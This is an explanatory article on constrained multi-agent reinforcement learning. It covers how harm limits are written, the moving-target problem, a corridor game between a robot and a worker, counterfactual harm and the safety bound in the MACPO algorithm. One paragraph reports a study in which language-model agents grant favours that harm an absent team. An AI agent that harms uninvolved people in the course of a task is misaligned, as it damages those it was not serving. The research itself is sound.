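# Limiting harm to other agents when those agents are also learning: constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning

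## Harm limits in a system of several learning agents

Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and at least one of them must keep some measured harm below a fixed limit. The agents may be robots, vehicles, trading programs or people. The field grew out of safe reinforcement learning, which deals with a single learner and addresses the problem that an agent that learns only to earn reward has no reason to avoid damage that doesn't affect its reward.

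Limiting harm is harder with a second learner because the amount of harm depends on what everyone does, and everyone's behaviour keeps changing. Suppose a company limits how often its delivery robot may endanger the people around it, and the robot meets that limit on the day it starts work. The people then get used to the robot and change their habits. The central difficulty of the subject is working out what the limit still guarantees after that change. The robot is a constrained agent, which is a learning agent whose behaviour must keep harm to others below a limit. The people are protected agents because the limit covers harm to them, and they are learning too.

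### One agent and one limit

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not help predict what happens next. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position, its load and the positions of people nearby.

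A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. Learning means adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected discounted total reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

The constrained Markov decision process, which goes back to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman, adds a second stream of numbers. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set it out, each step produces a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the agent has to solve

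maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

A cost that records harm to one named agent is a harm cost, and its limit d is the harm limit. The limit applies to an average over many possible runs, so it allows some harm, and a single bad run does not violate it. It also applies to a discounted total, so d is hard to interpret without knowing γ. Suppose a harm of size 1 occurs with the same probability p at every step. The average discounted total is then p/(1 − γ). A limit of 0.1 allows p up to 0.01 if γ is 0.9, but only up to 0.001 if γ is 0.99.

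A designer could instead subtract a penalty of w from the reward for every unit of harm. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, argue against choosing such weights by hand. Unlike a limit, which states the wanted result directly, a weight has no straightforward relation to how well the final policy meets the requirement, and they think finding a good one can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

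The best policy under a limit may have to randomise. For example, an agent might have two actions, one that earns 1 and does harm of 1 and another that earns nothing and does no harm, with expected harm limited to 0.3 per decision. If it always takes the same action, it either breaks the limit or earns nothing. If it takes the harmful action at random with probability 0.3, it earns 0.3 on average and meets the limit exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues report Altman's general result that a constrained problem with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that ignores history but may need to randomise.

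### Several agents, each with a limit

A Markov game, or stochastic game, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, extends the Markov decision process to several agents, who usually act at the same time. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. A constrained Markov game adds a harm cost cᵢ and a harm limit dᵢ for each agent i. A joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) assigns a policy to each agent, and it is feasible when the expected discounted total of cᵢ under π is at most dᵢ for every i.

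Feasibility is therefore a property of the joint policy. Whether one robot's policy meets a limit depends on the policies of all the other agents. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the MACPO algorithm for training cooperating teams, gives the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Each decision would be safe if the other car were not crossing.

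Published definitions differ on how one agent can harm another. Gu and colleagues define each agent's cost as depending on the state and that agent's own action, so other agents can raise it only with a delay, by changing the next state. In their example, a car crosses on a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting pedestrians, but the disturbed traffic soon creates hazards. Kushwaha and colleagues use a wider definition that lets a cost depend on the joint action, which a model needs if two agents can collide at the moment they act.

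The limits can also apply to the whole group or to each agent separately. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) gives each agent its own reward but sets one limit on a common cost. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021) gives every player its own costs to limit.

#### Shared and separate rewards

In a cooperative setting all agents receive the same reward. There is then a single quantity to maximise, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a collection of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, can define the goal as the feasible joint policy with the highest expected total reward. In a mixed setting the agents have their own rewards, which partly agree and partly conflict. (If the rewards always add up to the same constant, as in chess, the setting is fully competitive.)

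The difference shows up even in simple tasks. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes two agents gathering resources, with a small penalty for every step. If they share the reward, they do best by dividing the resources so that they finish quickly. If each is rewarded only for what it collects itself, an agent can gain by going first for the items nearest its rival, even though the whole job then takes longer.

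Kushwaha and colleagues report that most work on safe multi-agent learning assumes cooperation, partly because cooperative problems are easier to solve. But people in the same building as a robot seldom share its reward, so the mixed setting is probably more important for harm limits, though it is less developed.

#### Best responses and equilibria

In a mixed setting, "the best joint policy" has no obvious meaning, because one agent's gain may be another's loss. Game theory starts from the single agent and its best response to the others. A best response for agent i is any policy πᵢ that maximises its return Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is always to play paper. An agent can also have many best responses, since every policy does equally well against an opponent who picks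 each option with probability 1/3.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, even though both would earn more by cooperating. The definition of equilibrium also does not account for harm, so an ordinary best response may break every limit in the game. When limits apply, each agent can choose only policies that keep them. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that keeps every limit and from which no agent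 can gain by switching to another policy that keeps its own limits. The policies that keep an agent's limits depend on what the other agents do.

### Why a second learner changes the first one's environment

Agents can learn together or separately, whether or not they share a reward. In centralised training, one process uses information from all the agents to improve their policies, though the agents often act separately afterwards, each on its own observations. An independent learner updates its policy from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of its environment. A company can train its fleet of robots centrally, but it cannot control how pedestrians learn.

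Treating another learner as part of the surroundings causes a specific problem. Take two agents, and let the second follow the policy π₂. When the first agent takes action a in state s, the probability that it ends up in state s′ is

P₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the second agent's possible actions b. The rule P on the right describes the physical environment and never changes. P₁ is what the first agent actually experiences, and it changes every time the second agent updates π₂. The same averaging applies to the first agent's reward. An action that paid well last month may pay badly now, in what looks like exactly the same state.

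Single-agent algorithms assume that P₁ is fixed, because if it changes, past experience becomes a poor predictor of what the next action will do. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) identifies this non-stationarity, also known as the moving target problem, as what distinguishes multi-agent learning. A lone learner only has to converge on one fixed optimal strategy, but when several agents learn, the optimum itself changes. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the agents can then enter an endless cycle of adapting to each other. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one player tends to play rock, the other learns to play paper, which gives the first a reason to switch to scissors, and the cycle continues.

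How much this matters in practice varies. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, notes that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special cases but sometimes perform well enough in experiments. Giving the agents unrelated rewards reduces the problem without removing it. Maisonhaute and colleagues observe that even when an agent's reward depends only on the state and its own action, the other agents still affect how the state changes.

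Differences in learning speed also matter. If one agent learns much faster than another, the fast learner sees a nearly fixed environment and can settle on a good response to it. The slow learner faces an agent that is always close to a best response to the slow learner's current behavior. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe methods that exploit this by giving agents different learning rates. Only a designer who controls all the learners can do this, and a protected agent may well be outside the designer's control.

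*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected total reward can change while its own policy and the environment stay the same, because other agents have updated their policies. The same reasoning applies to expected harm. With one constrained agent and one protected agent, the limit has the form J_c(π₁, π₂) ≤ d, where the expected harm J_c depends on both agents' policies. If the protected agent changes its policy, the expected harm may rise above d or fall well below it, even if the constrained agent's policy stays the same.

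Records of past behaviour help only partly here, because the other agents would have learned different policies if the agent had behaved differently. Maisonhaute and colleagues raise this problem for regret, a common measure of learning that compares what an agent earned with what the best fixed policy would have earned against the policies the others actually followed. An estimate of how much harm a new robot policy would have caused has the same problem if it is based on logs of how people behaved around the old one.

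### A robot and a worker in a corridor

A small game illustrates these ideas. A robot and a worker both need a narrow corridor. At each encounter, the robot either goes or yields, and the worker either enters the corridor or takes a detour. They choose at the same time. Nothing carries over from one encounter to the next, so the game has a single state, and one can count rewards and harm per encounter without discounting.

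The robot goes with probability x, and the worker enters with probability y. These probabilities are their entire policies, and both can change because both agents learn. The robot earns 2 for going and 0 for yielding, whatever the worker does. The worker earns 3 for entering when the robot yields, −5 for entering when the robot goes, and 1 for taking a detour. Their rewards are separate, so this is a mixed setting. The harm cost to the worker is 1 if the robot goes and the worker enters, and 0 otherwise.

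| | Worker enters (probability y) | Worker detours (probability 1 − y) |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes (probability x)** | robot 2, worker −5, harm 1 | robot 2, worker 1, harm 0 |
| **Robot yields (probability 1 − x)** | robot 0, worker 3, harm 0 | robot 0, worker 1, harm 0 |

Both proceed with probability xy, so the expected harm is also xy. Only the robot is subject to the harm limit, which requires xy ≤ 0.1. The worker chooses whichever option is worth more on average. Entering is worth 3(1 − x) − 5x = 3 − 8x on average, and a detour is always worth 1. The worker's best response is therefore to enter when x < 0.25 and take the detour when x > 0.25. At x = 0.25, the two options are worth the same.

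## Writing the limit: whose harm is counted and who must keep it low

The corridor limit, xy ≤ 0.1, reflects several choices that a designer could have made differently. It counts only collisions, which take two simultaneous actions, so a worker who gives up the corridor altogether counts as unharmed. It binds only the robot and caps an average, and it doesn't specify which of the worker's policies y stands for. Changing any one of these choices changes what the robot may do.

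### One agent's action or everyone's

The harm cost for agent i can depend on the state and that agent's own action, cᵢ(s, aᵢ), or on the state and every agent's action, cᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). Gu and colleagues use the own-action form in MACPO and consider it realistic. It is also convenient for training because, as Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, each agent can estimate its costs from local information, whose size does not grow with the number of agents.

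The corridor game does not fit the own-action form. The worker is harmed only if it enters while the robot goes, so no fixed function of the worker's action gives the harm. A cost of 1 for every entry would be too high whenever the robot yields. A cost of x per entry would be right on average only until the robot changes x. A modeller could add a state meaning "the worker has just been hit" and assign the cost to the worker one step later, but this discounts the harm by an extra factor of γ.

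Another solution is to assign a cost of 1 each time the robot goes, whatever the worker does. The limit becomes x ≤ 0.1, and nothing the worker does can break it. But this cost measures risky conduct rather than harm, so it restrains the robot even when the worker has taken the detour.

Aydeniz and colleagues argue for joint-action costs in cooperating teams, because a collision between two agents can make the whole team fail. They write that joint information usually improves estimates of future cost, but the method scales badly. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions. If agents can hurt each other at the moment they act, a designer probably has to accept this poor scaling or limit conduct instead.

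### Which agent has to keep the limit

Naming the agent that suffers the harm does not settle who must prevent it. If c_k records harm to agent k, the limit can enter the learning problem of any agent i:

maximise Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) over πᵢ, subject to J_{c_k}(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ d_k.

Agent i could be the harmed agent itself. In the corridor, that would require the worker to keep y ≤ 0.1/x. If the robot goes with probability 0.2, the worker would earn 1.4 on average by entering every time, but the limit would let it enter only half the time, for an average of 1.2. The worker would give up reward to protect itself, while the robot could go as often as it liked.

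Binding every agent makes sense for a team with one designer. Aydeniz and colleagues describe two versions, both using Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on the penalty for harm. Each agent learns its own multiplier under individual limits, while all the agents share one under a team limit. A shared limit doesn't determine how the agents divide the burden of meeting it. For example, the policies x = 1, y = 0.1 and x = 0.1, y = 1 both give expected harm of 0.1, but the first nearly shuts the worker out of the corridor. A limit on total harm to several people is weaker still. Protecting each person requires a separate limit for each, because a total of 0.2 for two workers permits harm of 0.2 to one of them and none to the other.

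The remaining option is to bind only the agent that can cause the harm, so the robot must keep x ≤ 0.1/y. A reasonable test of this rule is whether the agent can comply whatever the others do. The robot can comply by yielding. With two robots in the building, the rule may fail this test, because one robot can use up the whole allowance and leave the other in breach as soon as it moves. Giving each robot half the allowance solves this, though it wastes whatever one of them doesn't need.

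Sometimes the harmed party is absent and can't protect itself. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. Penalising this harm reduced its rate from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours designed as traps. The agents also granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%), so part of the reduction in harm came from helping less.

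Protecting one agent can also harm another. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) study a learner whose reward includes a weighted share of other agents' rewards. In one of their examples, three agents walk to an exit and lose 1 point of reward per step, and one of them loses 20 if anybody crosses its garden. A learner that gives the garden's owner a weight of 1 walks around the garden. At a weight of 10, it loses 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too. A limit on harm to the garden's owner alone would not count the third agent's extra steps.

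### Average harm, harm at each step, or the chance of harm

The standard limit caps the expected discounted total, but a designer could write two other conditions instead:

- a limit on every step: c_t ≤ κ for all t
- a limit on probability: P(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … > κ) ≤ δ

Here κ is the largest acceptable amount of harm and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it.

The average is the easiest to train with because costs add up in the same way as rewards. But it treats a 1% chance of harm of size 10 as equal to a certain harm of 0.1. A limit on the average can also sound stricter than it is. If expected harm is 0.1 per encounter and encounters are independent, the chance of at least one collision in ten encounters is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require the collision probability xy to be about 0.005, which is twenty times lower.

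A limit on average cost also gives some control over probability. If costs are never negative and their expected total is at most d, then by Markov's inequality the chance of a total of k or more is at most d/k. A designer can also limit the chance of any harm at all within the standard model. To do this, the designer includes in the state whether harm has already happened, assigns a cost of 1 to the first harm and 0 to any later harm, and does not discount. Over a task of fixed length, the expected total cost then equals the probability that harm occurs.

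A limit on every step suits harm that must not be offset by safer steps later. Gu and colleagues mention CMIX, a 2021 method that changes the team's reward to account for peak violations, but note that it gives no rigorous guarantee during training. In the corridor, allowing no collision at any encounter means xy = 0, so the robot could go only if the worker were certain to take the detour.

How often harm occurs is also separate from how large it is. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the harm rate of an action a as

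HR(s; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | s),

where Y(a) is the outcome an individual would have under a, and a′ is a reference action. Their harm value is the expected size of the loss. In their example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than on medication. Switching to medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. Li and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome instead of imposing a limit, but a designer could cap the same quantity.

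### Which policy of the protected agent to assume

Expected harm depends on the protected agent's policy, so a limit on harm is incomplete unless it specifies which policy to use. The table applies four ways of choosing that policy to the corridor, where π₁ is the robot's policy and π₂ is the worker's.

| Worker's policy | Condition | Harm at x = 0.5 | Robot policies that meet a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
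| Frozen at y = 0.2 | J_c(π₁, π₂) ≤ d for one fixed π₂ | 0.10 | x ≤ 0.5 |
| Current, for example y = 0.4 | J_c(π₁, π₂) ≤ d, checked again whenever π₂ changes | 0.20 | x ≤ 0.25 |
| Best response | J_c(π₁, π₂) ≤ d for every best response π₂ to π₁ | 0 | x ≤ 0.1 or x > 0.25 |
| Worst case | J_c(π₁, π₂) ≤ d for every possible π₂ | 0.50 | x ≤ 0.1 |

If the people around the robot follow fixed policies, the robot faces an ordinary single-learner constrained problem, and a company can estimate the harm from records of how people behave. Alamdari and colleagues assume fixed policies. In their basic model, the other agents act only after the learner has finished, using policies they already have. Their policies are also fixed in the version where everyone acts at once.

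In one of their experiments, two agents share a workshop with one key, and both need it to finish a task. A learner that ignores the other agent leaves with the key, and gets a reward of −24 while the other agent gets −123. Returning the key lowers the learner's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the other agent's reward makes the learner return it. Above a weight of 1, the learner lets the other agent use the key first. The result depends on the other agent's hand-written policy, which always puts the key back. If the other agent were also learning, it might find it better to keep the key. In another experiment the second agent does learn, but it enters only after the first has left.

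The assumption can remove any reason for restraint. If the worker always takes the detour and the robot treats that as fixed, the worker earns 1 whatever the robot does, so yielding is not worthwhile for the robot however heavily the worker's reward is weighted.

Gu and colleagues evaluate the limits under the agents' current joint policy, and MACPO's training procedure aims to meet them after every update. This accounts for changes in the protected agent's behaviour, but it requires up-to-date knowledge of that behaviour.

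A best-response limit takes adaptation into account from the start. It relies on a correct model of the worker's reward and on a worker who has had time to learn how the robot behaves. It also permits low and high values of x but not those between 0.1 and 0.25, where the worker still finds it worth entering and the expected harm, x, is too high. Above 0.25, the worker stays away and harm drops to zero. A robot that earns 2 each time it goes would therefore choose x = 1, the most aggressive policy, and still comply with the limit.

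Limiting harm in the worst case requires no model of the worker, but it restricts the robot to x ≤ 0.1, with average earnings of 0.2, compared with 1 under the frozen policy and 2 under the best response. The worst case is a worker who enters the robot's path every time. That behaviour is not far-fetched in this game, because it is also the worker's best response to a robot that goes 10% of the time. If the worker gained nothing by entering, the limit would give up a lot of earnings to guard against unlikely behaviour.

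### Harm counted from zero or from a baseline

A worker that always detours has a harm cost of zero, even though it earned 3 before the robot arrived and earns 1 now. To capture that loss, a designer has to compare the worker's situation with a baseline.

Alamdari and colleagues use the situation the learner found when it started. They give the learner credit for

Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)),

where s₀ is the initial state, s′ is the state in which the learner finishes, and each V is a possible measure of how well another agent can do from a given state. P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. Making others worse off lowers the credit, and making them better off does not raise it. In one example, a learner has to leave a doll somewhere for other agents to play with. If it maximises their average value, it puts the doll close to most of them. If it maximises the worst-off agent's value,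 it minimises the distance to the farthest one. With the formula above, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would hurt one agent.

Other baselines in side-effect research include what would have happened if the agent had never acted and what would happen if it did nothing at the current step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the second, which never penalises inaction and does not penalise the same effect repeatedly. By contrast, using the starting state as the baseline can penalise an agent for changes it did not cause.

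The one-step baseline works badly when the protected agent has learned. Suppose the worker has learned to detour every day, and the robot yields just once. The worker doesn't know the robot will yield, so they still detour and still earn 1. The baseline measures no loss in any single encounter because the worker is responding to the robot's general habit.

#### Counterfactual harm and the person who reacts

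Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a general definition. They compare the action an agent took, a, with a default action, ā, and define expected harm as

E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))].

U(a) is how well off a person is after a, and U(ā) is how well off the same person would have been after ā. The maximum is inside the expectation, so a benefit to one person cannot cancel harm to another.

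In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive. Compared with no treatment, the first does no harm, while the second has a harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered anyway. Survival rates alone can't distinguish the two treatments, since they show only that the harm of each is at most 0.2.

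Richens and colleagues also prove that maximising an objective based only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise, can lead to needless harm after some change in how actions produce outcomes. This holds even if the agent retrains after the change, provided the person's preferences depend on outcomes to some degree. The theorem is about objectives to maximise, so it does not directly cover limits. But an ordinary harm cost c(s, a) is also based only on what happens, and people can change the link between actions and outcomes by changing their habits.

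Under this definition, the designer supplies a causal model that includes how the affected person reacts, and must choose whether to recompute that reaction under the default action. Total harm is calculated by recomputing everyone's reactions, and direct harm by keeping them as they actually were. In the corridor example at x = 0.5, suppose the worker detours and the default is that the robot is absent. If the worker can re-adapt, it would enter and earn 3 instead of 1, so the total harm is 2. If its detour stays fixed, it earns 1 with or without the robot, so the direct harm is 0.

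Richens and colleagues give a case where the opposite choice seems right. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. The total harm is zero because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, but the harm Alice did becomes visible if Eve's behaviour is held fixed. In the corridor, holding the worker's behaviour fixed hides the harm. Eve is another possible cause of harm, whereas the worker is the victim, so for a harm limit it seems best to let the protected agent re-adapt in the baseline, even if other potential wrongdoers stay fixed. Richens and colleagues also suggest that designers might give less weight to indirect harm that passes through other agents' actions, but in the corridor this would discount the very loss that the worker suffers.

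*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) found that much of an action's effect on the outcome is often indirect, passing through other agents' behaviour. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the part of an effect that passes through other agents' later actions from the part that passes through changes in the state. Both analyses trace reactions within a single run, but the worker learned its detour over many runs, so a baseline also has to include what the worker would have learned.

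More recent definitions of harm do not remove this difficulty. Li and colleagues assume that individuals are independent of one another and that the rules producing their outcomes do not change over time. Their harm rate also depends on how a person's outcomes under two actions are correlated. No data can reveal this correlation, since nobody receives both actions, so they recommend trying a range of values. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an observer can approximately infer from an AI system's behaviour how much harm the system itself expects from a decision, relative to a default decision.

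Choosing the default action also requires a judgement about what people are entitled to. In an example from Richens and colleagues, someone doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. This doesn't harm Bob if she is a friend with no obligation to him, but it does if she is a shop assistant and he has already paid. Using an absent robot as the baseline likewise assumes that the worker has a claim to the corridor. If the company built the corridor for the robot, the worker's detour might be the proper default, and the measured loss would be zero.

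#### Avoidance cost

The corridor makes it possible to split the worker's loss into two parts. Without the robot, the worker earns 3. With the robot, it earns y(3 − 8x) + (1 − y) on average, so its loss is

3 − [y(3 − 8x) + (1 − y)] = 2(1 − y) + 8xy.

The term 8xy is the loss from collisions, each of which turns a reward of 3 into −5. The term 2(1 − y) is the avoidance cost, the reward a protected agent gives up to avoid harm. At x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, the collision loss is 0.8 and the avoidance cost is 1.6. If the worker learns to detour every time, the collision loss falls to zero and the avoidance cost rises to 2. A limit on the harm cost alone would be fully met, because it leaves out the avoidance cost.

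When the worker plays its best response, the two parts add up to 8x for x up to 0.25, and to 2 for any higher x. Unlike the harm cost, this total never falls when the robot becomes more aggressive. Limiting it to 0.8 would allow only x ≤ 0.1, so a robot that always moves would no longer comply.

Calculating avoidance cost requires knowing what the protected agent wants, and designers often don't. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) deals with bystanders whose goals are unknown by measuring their empowerment, meaning their ability to control their environment. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding an agent for leaving others able to start the tasks they may want to do. That measure needs careful definition, because a worker can always start walking down a corridor, even when a robot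 is coming the other way. The baseline is also hard to measure in practice. A company can observe what the worker earns without the robot only before the robot arrives, or by withdrawing it long enough for the worker to start using the corridor again.

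## Training a cooperating team: updates in turn inside a trust region

When one designer trains every agent, the designer can coordinate how their policies change. The best-known method for doing this under harm limits is MACPO, which Gu and colleagues designed for a team that shares one reward. Each agent has its own limits, written with own-action costs. The claim for MACPO is that the team meets every limit after every update, not just at the end of training. This is a strong claim, and whether it holds depends on how every agent in the system learns.

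### Why the agents update one after another

A modified corridor game shows what goes wrong when all agents update at once. Suppose a second robot replaces the worker, and one company trains both robots, rewarding each with the sum of the two original rewards. The team gets −3 if both proceed into the corridor, 3 if exactly one does and 1 if neither does. At first, each robot proceeds 10% of the time, so the average team reward is 1.32.

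Either robot could improve on this by proceeding more often, because the other is usually out of the way. If one always proceeded, the average would rise to 2.4. But if both switch at once, they always collide and the team gets −3. If they update in turn, one switches to always proceeding, the other then learns to always detour, and the team gets 3.

To apply this idea to larger problems, MACPO uses advantages. Let V(s) be the expected discounted total reward from state s under the current joint policy, and let Q(s, a) be the same total if the team starts with the joint action a. The advantage of a is Q(s, a) − V(s), and for several agents it splits into one term for each:

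A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

Here Aₕ is what agent h's action adds, compared with its usual behaviour, given the actions of the agents before it. In the corridor, one robot's advantage for proceeding is 2.4 − 1.32 = 1.08. If that robot proceeds, the other's advantage for proceeding is −3 − 2.4 = −5.4. The sum is −4.32, which is the advantage of both proceeding. If each robot were updated without accounting for the other's change, the predicted gain from proceeding would be 1.08 for each.

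The decomposition holds for any reward function, since each term is a difference between successive values and the intermediate values cancel. If each agent in turn finds a change that helps, given the changes already made, the combined changes also help. MACPO draws a new random order of agents at each iteration. The order can matter. In the corridor example, the robot that updates first ends up using the corridor.

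### Keeping each update small

The advantages describe the old joint policy. Once the agents change their behaviour, they visit different states and react differently there, so the old estimates become less accurate. MACPO therefore keeps each new policy inside a trust region, a bound on how far a policy may move in one update. It measures the distance by KL divergence, which for a policy that takes one of two actions, with the probability of one of them changing from x to x′, is

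KL = x ln(x/x′) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − x′)).

A change from 20% to 21.8% gives a KL divergence of about 0.001, and a change from 20% to 40% gives about 0.09. The divergence is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old policy sometimes took.

On its turn, agent h looks for the policy that maximises its surrogate return minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. The surrogate return is the average of Aₕ over the states that the old joint policy visits, with the agents earlier in the order already using their new policies. Keeping the old policy scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. Because the penalty is large enough to cover the error from using old states, the team's true return can't fall.

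### The bound on harm

Harm has a surrogate too. Write πᵢ for agent i's old policy, π̄ᵢ for its new one, and A_c(s, aᵢ) for its cost advantage, the extra expected harm cost from taking action aᵢ in state s. The surrogate cost L_c(π̄ᵢ) is the average of A_c over the old states and agent i's new actions. In their Lemma 4.3, Gu and colleagues state that

J_c(π̄) ≤ J_c(π) + L_c(π̄ᵢ) + M · Σₕ KLmax(πₕ, π̄ₕ), where M = 4γ · max|A_c| / (1 − γ)².

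KLmax is the largest KL divergence in any state, and the sum runs over every agent. The right-hand side is the current expected harm, plus the predicted effect of agent i's own change, plus an allowance for error. The derivation applies a 2015 bound for a single learner to the whole team, treating the team as one learner. Since the agents choose their actions independently, the team's KL divergence in a state is the sum of the agents' individual divergences.

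Each agent accepts only policies that keep this upper bound within its own limit, minus the allowance earlier agents have used. It must also leave enough margin under the other agents' limits. If M is 39,600 and another agent's expected harm is 10 below its limit, the agents' KL movements can total only about 0.00025 before they use up that margin, even if the other agent's surrogate cost doesn't change.

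Theorem 4.4 combines the two results. If all agents follow the procedure, the team's return never falls and every joint policy in the sequence meets every limit. The theorem requires exact advantages for all states and actions, and an exact solution to each agent's maximisation problem. It also requires a feasible starting policy, because the formula for the permitted KL movement can otherwise give a negative number.

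#### What an outside learner does to the bound

Suppose γ = 0.99 and max|A_c| = 1. Then M = 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600. If someone outside the team changes their policy by a KL divergence of only 0.001, such as a worker who enters the corridor 21.8% of the time instead of 20%, the bound rises by 39.6. When each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so this increase is about two fifths of the maximum.

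A larger change makes the bound useless. If the worker goes from 20% to 40%, the bound rises by more than 3,600. If the worker stops using the corridor, the bound becomes infinite, even though collisions end. KL divergence measures how much behaviour has changed, not whether the change makes harm more likely.

The team cannot reserve an allowance for the worker in advance either, because it doesn't control how far the worker's policy will move. The guarantee therefore holds only if every agent follows the procedure. A shorter horizon reduces the allowance. With γ = 0.9, M is 360 and a KL change of 0.001 adds 0.36, out of a possible total of 10. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) derives the same kind of bound with 2γ in place of 4γ. This halves the allowance, but at γ = 0.99 it is still 19.8, about a fifth of the possible total.

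#### A gap in the proof

The bound also has a problem inside the team. The single-learner result uses the advantage of the complete action, which for a team is the joint action. In the proof of Lemma 4.3, Gu and colleagues replace it with the advantage of agent i's own action, averaged over the old behaviour of the others. This replacement is valid only if the others' actions have no effect on agent i's later costs, but the model explicitly allows such effects, as in the red-light example.

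A small case shows that the bound can fail. A robot blocks an exit with probability p. If it does, a worker suffers harm of 1 at the next step and the task ends. The worker's expected harm is γp, so it becomes five times as large if the robot raises p from 0.1 to 0.5. But the worker's actions make no difference to this harm, so its cost advantage is zero everywhere, and so are its surrogate cost and M. The bound therefore wrongly implies that nothing the robot does can increase the worker's harm.

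A sound version would use the cost advantage of the joint action. Each agent's surrogate cost would then depend on everyone's new policies, and each agent would have to check how its update affects the harm of every other agent. Theorem 4.4's proof that the limits hold relies on the faulty bound, so it fails too. The proof that reward never falls is unaffected, because it uses the joint advantage throughout. Zhao and colleagues repeat the faulty step in their own derivation.

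### From the theorem to a working algorithm

No one can compute a KL divergence in every state of a large problem. The working version of MACPO limits the average KL divergence over the visited states to a fixed number δ, and drops the large error allowance from the harm limit. It represents each policy by a neural network, and looks for a small change Δ in the network's parameters that solves

maximise gᵀΔ subject to J_c(π) − d + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

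The vectors g and b are the gradients of the surrogate return and the surrogate cost, and the matrix H describes how fast the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. This linear-quadratic approximation treats the return and cost as linear in the parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic.

In the original corridor game, the robot has only one parameter, its probability x of going. Suppose the worker enters with a fixed probability of 0.4, x starts at 0.2 and δ is 0.001. The slope of the robot's reward is 2, the slope of harm is 0.4, and H is 1/(x(1 − x)) = 6.25. Expected harm is 0.08, so the limit of 0.1 would let x rise by 0.05. The trust region allows a rise of only about 0.018, so the first update brings x to about 0.218. The second brings it to about 0.236, and the third stops at 0.25, where expected harm reaches the limit.

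With real networks, H is too large to invert directly, so MACPO uses the conjugate gradient method to find the update direction. Because the step is approximate, it can still break a limit. MACPO therefore runs a line search, which tries the full step and then shorter ones until one improves the surrogate return and meets the limits on the sampled data.

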